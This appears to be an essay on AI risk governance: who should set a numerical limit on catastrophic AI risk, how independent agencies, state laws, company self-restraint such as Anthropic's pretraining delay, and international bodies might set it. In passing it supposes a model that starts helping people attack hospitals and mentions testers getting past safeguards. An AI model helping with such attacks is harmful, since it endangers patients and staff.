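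### Instructions an agency can follow

Tucker's delegation criteria help a legislature decide whether to create an independent agency, and his design precepts cover how to do it. The most important precept is that legislators should give the agency a clear objective after a public debate, stated so that people can monitor the agency's progress.

Many objectives in American law fail this test. Tucker cites the communications regulator, which must serve the "public convenience, interest, or necessity", and the energy regulator, which must keep charges "just and reasonable". A vague objective also gives the president more power through appointments. If the law requires only "reasonable" safety, a president can change policy without Congress by appointing commissioners who consider more risk reasonable. A numerical standard in the law makes this much harder.

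For AI, legislators could set a yearly limit on the chance that any one model contributes to more than 50 deaths, and a much lower limit for extinction. They would also need a limit for all models together, since the risks add up. The agency would decide how to test the models and what safeguards they need.

Several of the other precepts are about discretion. Members of the agency should vote, with one vote each, so that the public can see when they disagree. They should publish the principles they intend to follow. They should interfere with people's freedom no more than their objective requires, so an agency that could make a model safe with a filter should not ban the model. They should disclose enough for elected politicians to judge whether to keep, change or abolish the arrangement.

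Monitoring is the hardest precept to apply to extinction risk. Legislators would have to rely on indirect measures, such as how often testers get past a model's safeguards or how many dangerous incidents companies report. An agency might then concentrate on improving these figures instead of safety. Unannounced tests by people outside the agency would help.

Tucker wants legislators to settle in advance what happens in an emergency. If an agency could contain a disaster only by exceeding its powers, elected politicians might formally extend those powers for a limited time. If it could act within its powers but in a way nobody had imagined, it should consult politicians first. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act of 2004 puts a similar limit on ministers. They can issue emergency regulations immediately, but the regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30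 days even if it does.

An AI agency could likewise halt a model for a week on its own authority, but need approval to extend the halt. That would give it time to investigate a model that had started helping people attack hospitals, while limiting the harm if the halt was a mistake. The agency would need a way to preserve evidence, though, or a company could wait for the order to lapse.

Legislators may also want to change which decisions they delegate. In The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, Tucker argues that politics and administration are not neatly divided, and that only politics can determine what counts as political. For example, few people now care how an agency samples a model's answers, but if the method turned out to miss dangers to speakers of less common languages, the public might reasonably want their representatives to take an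 interest.

### Who sets the acceptable level now

Frontier AI companies mostly decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the safety chapter. Over nine months, they consulted companies and civil society and specified in great detail how a company should judge its risks, but not how much risk it may accept.

A company that signs the code defines its own tiers of risk, based mainly on what its models can do. At least one tier must lie beyond the current model's abilities. The company describes the safeguards each tier requires, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and allows for an "appropriate" safety margin. It may proceed only if it concludes that the remaining risk is acceptable, and it must explain why. It must also tell the Commission's AI Office whether governments or other outsiders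 influence such decisions, but it doesn't have to give outsiders any influence.

AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* credits the Code with making companies decide in advance which capabilities would be unacceptable. That seems right, because a company is more likely to choose honestly before it has a finished product and impatient investors. But the company can change its risk tiers later if it records what it changed and why. In the riverside town, this would be like letting the stallholders paint the mark on the quay, and repaint it if they kept a record.

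Under the AI Act itself, the Commission can still make a company reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model. But it has no numerical limit of its own that a company could break, so it would have to argue that the company's judgement was wrong. It would also need staff. The experts who led the drafting wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, and warned that nobody there had the job of studying what was coming next.

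American state laws leave the same gap. California's law requires a large developer to describe the thresholds it uses to identify catastrophic risk, and the state can fine it for lying or for breaking its own plan. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, has published a template that marks which parts of a safety plan derive from the European code and the Californian law. A company could complete the template truthfully and follow the resulting plan fully, but still take more risk than most Californians would accept.

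New York came closer to setting a limit. The bill its legislature passed in 2025 would have prohibited companies from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". That standard was vague, but a court could have disagreed with a company about whether a risk was unreasonable. The 2026 rewrite dropped the prohibition.

At the federal level, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House in September 2026 (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It calls for outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. President Trump called it "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce it in court.

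Juries of ordinary citizens may indirectly set the level of care that AI companies must take. Mowshowitz reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with safety laws. Mowshowitz agrees. A jury would then decide what was reasonable, but only after somebody had been harmed, and a severe enough catastrophe could leave too few people to hold a trial.

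Amodei also wants a federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed. But companies sell the same models across the country, so one state's choice can set the level of risk for others. If California demanded a lower risk than Texas, and companies would not give up the Californian market, Texans would get California's level too.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November 2026 Anthropic set a limit for itself and acted on it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed new safety laws and described steps that Anthropic had taken without waiting for them. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes one of these steps. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. No incident had prompted the delay; Anthropic had decided that the model required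 better security and alignment than the company could then provide.

Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial, since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated from a model that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thought the model slightly underestimated the effect (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

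So waiting 42 days may postpone the danger by about 6% of that time. Anthropic will also wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using each new frontier model to improve later ones, and this shorter wait may delay the danger more. Lifland estimates that if the practice continued throughout the period when AI was taking over AI research, it would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four.

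These estimates are useful to a legislator who wants to know how much a delay would harm or help people. If useful capabilities follow roughly the same timetable as dangerous ones, postponing training by six weeks would make a patient who needs a more advanced model to find her treatment wait only a few extra days. But the estimates don't measure the main benefit Anthropic had in mind. If the extra weeks stop a criminal group from stealing the model, they could be very valuable even if they delay dangerous capabilities by only two days.

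Anthropic alone chose the standard for the delay, and nobody outside the company has to agree in January that it has met that standard. Its competitors don't have to adopt the standard either. After an earlier slowdown at Anthropic, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that pacing should be predictable, verifiable and common to the leading companies instead of depending on ad hoc decisions.

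Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is more suspicious. He argues that Amodei's moral concerns conflict with his financial interests, and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares in Anthropic to the public. Karpf also rejects the comparison between outside monitors at AI companies and bank regulators, because banks know that their regulators can get the government to punish them.

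Amodei now largely agrees with his critics that big technology companies should not regulate themselves, a warning reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). He wants the government to have a clear procedure for blocking the release, training or internal use of a model that presents an "unacceptable risk". Lifland supports this, but expects disputes over individual decisions because the science of measuring AI risk is so immature.

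Better science would settle only some of those disputes, because it can't determine what "unacceptable" means. Amodei also writes that with the right choices people can make AI's risks "very small". A reader might take this to mean 1 in 100 or 1 in a million, so a law would have to be more exact.

Amodei's proposed speed limit has a similar gap. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait "substantially". Lifland estimates that the initial wait would postpone the automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. An agency that lengthened it several times over could therefore change when millions of people lose their jobs or get better medicines. Legislators could limit this power by setting a maximum wait of, say, 180 days and requiring a vote to exceed it.

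### Speed, secrecy and lobbying

One good reason to give experts more power than this is that legislatures are slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who needs a day to say hello to another tree. In four years AI models went from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Over much the same period Congress passed no general law on AI safety, though Stanton expects Democrats might try after they take control of both houses in January 2027.

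Speed is essential for testing methods and emergency orders, and an agency can update a test in a week. The acceptable level of risk doesn't have to change nearly so often. British regulators have used the 1 in 10,000 limit for more than thirty years, while reactors and the methods for assessing them have changed considerably. Legislators might review a limit for AI every two or three years, as they learn more about the benefits.

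Some evidence, such as the details of the cryptography discoveries of December 2026, is also too dangerous to publish. But legislators can hear evidence in private, as Congress's intelligence committees do, and they can publish a limit even if the evidence that a model exceeds it stays secret.

Alesina and Tabellini's work suggests that officials may resist lobbying better than politicians. A numerical limit would make lobbying harder in either case. A company can ask an agency to "streamline" a test without attracting much attention, but it would struggle to ask quietly for a tenfold increase in the permitted risk of catastrophe.

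The strongest reason to delegate is still Majone's argument that politicians with short time horizons find it hard to keep their promises. It supports giving an agency the power to enforce the limit legislators have set, even against the government's wishes.

### Hidden choices and captured agencies

Technical language can hide a political decision. If an agency announced that it had adopted an "appropriate safety margin", few newspapers would report it. But suppose the margin meant treating every model as twice as capable as tests suggested, and this delayed a cancer drug by a year. Many people would want to know, and some would object. The agency should therefore have to explain in plain words who gains and who loses from its important technical choices.

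Experts may also share the outlook of the companies they regulate. The European code's drafters recommended that the AI Office copy Britain's AI Security Institute, which pays unusually well for government and has recruited staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They are probably right that a regulator without such people would be helpless. But some recruits will have old friends at those companies or hope to return. Barring them from going back for two years would reduce this problem, though it would also make some good candidates refuse the job.

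Another danger is that an agency told both to promote the AI industry and to keep it safe will be tempted to concentrate on whichever mission brings more praise. America's Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1974, when Congress split it up and gave regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Tucker would allow one body to have several missions only if they were closely connected and each had its own committee.

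Finally, voters can't dismiss an agency's members. Legislators could make up for this partly by letting the agency's powers expire after five years unless they voted to renew them. This would guarantee a regular debate but weaken the commitment that justified the agency's independence, because a company that disliked the rules could wait for them to expire. As a compromise, legislators could let the agency's power to impose long delays expire but keep its powers to inspect and test, so that dangerous models would still be scrutinized if they failed to agree on renewal.

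### Without a world electorate

All of this assumes there is a legislature to set the level. An AI catastrophe could kill people in every country, but no legislature represents all of them, so it is unclear who could give an international agency a mandate.

The usual view is that states can give a political mandate. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about superintelligence, proposes that an international body authorise AI development. If a developer exceeded the treaty's limits without permission, the treaty's members would assume that it was trying to build superintelligence, and the developer would have to prove otherwise. This presumption could be justified if a single mistake might kill everyone, but it would harm a hospital whose harmless project exceeded the limit, so governments should not leave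 the decision to adopt it to lawyers and engineers.

State consent has advantages because governments can negotiate over costs, as they did to protect the ozone layer, and some answer to voters. But nearly three-quarters of the world's people live in autocracies, according to the V-Dem Institute, and their governments' consent is weak evidence that the people themselves consent.

Requiring consent for every precaution also protects the countries that impose the risk better than those that only bear it. A country can let a company build a dangerous model without anyone's permission, but other countries cannot bind it to a treaty unless it agrees.

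Domestic rules may not be enough. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, longer than America's lead over China, so it would probably require an agreement between the two countries. Amodei considers a pause both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Experts can help with parts of this disagreement, such as how long alignment research will take, but they can't determine how much extra risk of extinction is worth accepting to avoid living under a foreign dictatorship.

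*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July statement signed by AI company employees, made a more limited request. It called for an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development, since every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Experts could build these tools before governments agree on when to use them.

Nearly every country belongs to the United Nations, but its votes are a poor substitute for a popular vote. In the General Assembly, Tuvalu has the same vote as India, and countries with only about 8% of the world's people could form a two-thirds majority. Most of the Assembly's resolutions are not binding. The Security Council can bind countries, but the United States and China, which lead in AI, can each veto its decisions. The UN's scientific panel on AI has the narrower and more suitable job of assessing the evidence without prescribing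 policy.

The ozone treaty has a better voting rule. Once the parties have agreed to control a chemical, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits for all of them if it includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others. In practice, they have agreed without a vote. A treaty on AI could use a similar rule and also require the majority to represent most of the world's population. Countries would consent once, when they joined, and poorer countries could later block a limit that put too much of the burden on them. China and the United States might refuse to join on those terms.

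Citizens' assemblies try to consult people directly. Organisers choose members by lottery, and the members hear from experts, discuss the question and make recommendations. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion, but the electorate made the decision in a 2018 referendum, in which two-thirds of voters approved the change.

A Global Assembly of 100 people discussed climate change in 2021, but no global referendum followed. Such a small group can also miss people who have a great deal at stake. If 1% of humanity has a fatal illness that advanced AI might cure, a random group of 100 has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of including none of them. With 1,000 members, that chance would be almost zero.

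Members of a citizens' assembly could spend several weeks learning about the evidence and then say what chance of extinction they would accept in exchange for faster growth or longer lives, a question that opinion polls have neglected. If assemblies in India, Nigeria, Brazil and the United States gave similar answers, governments would have a much better basis for an international limit. Widely different answers would at least show negotiators what they had to bargain over. The assemblies could not bind anyone or remove an international agency that ignored them, so the agency would still need to get its legal authority from states.
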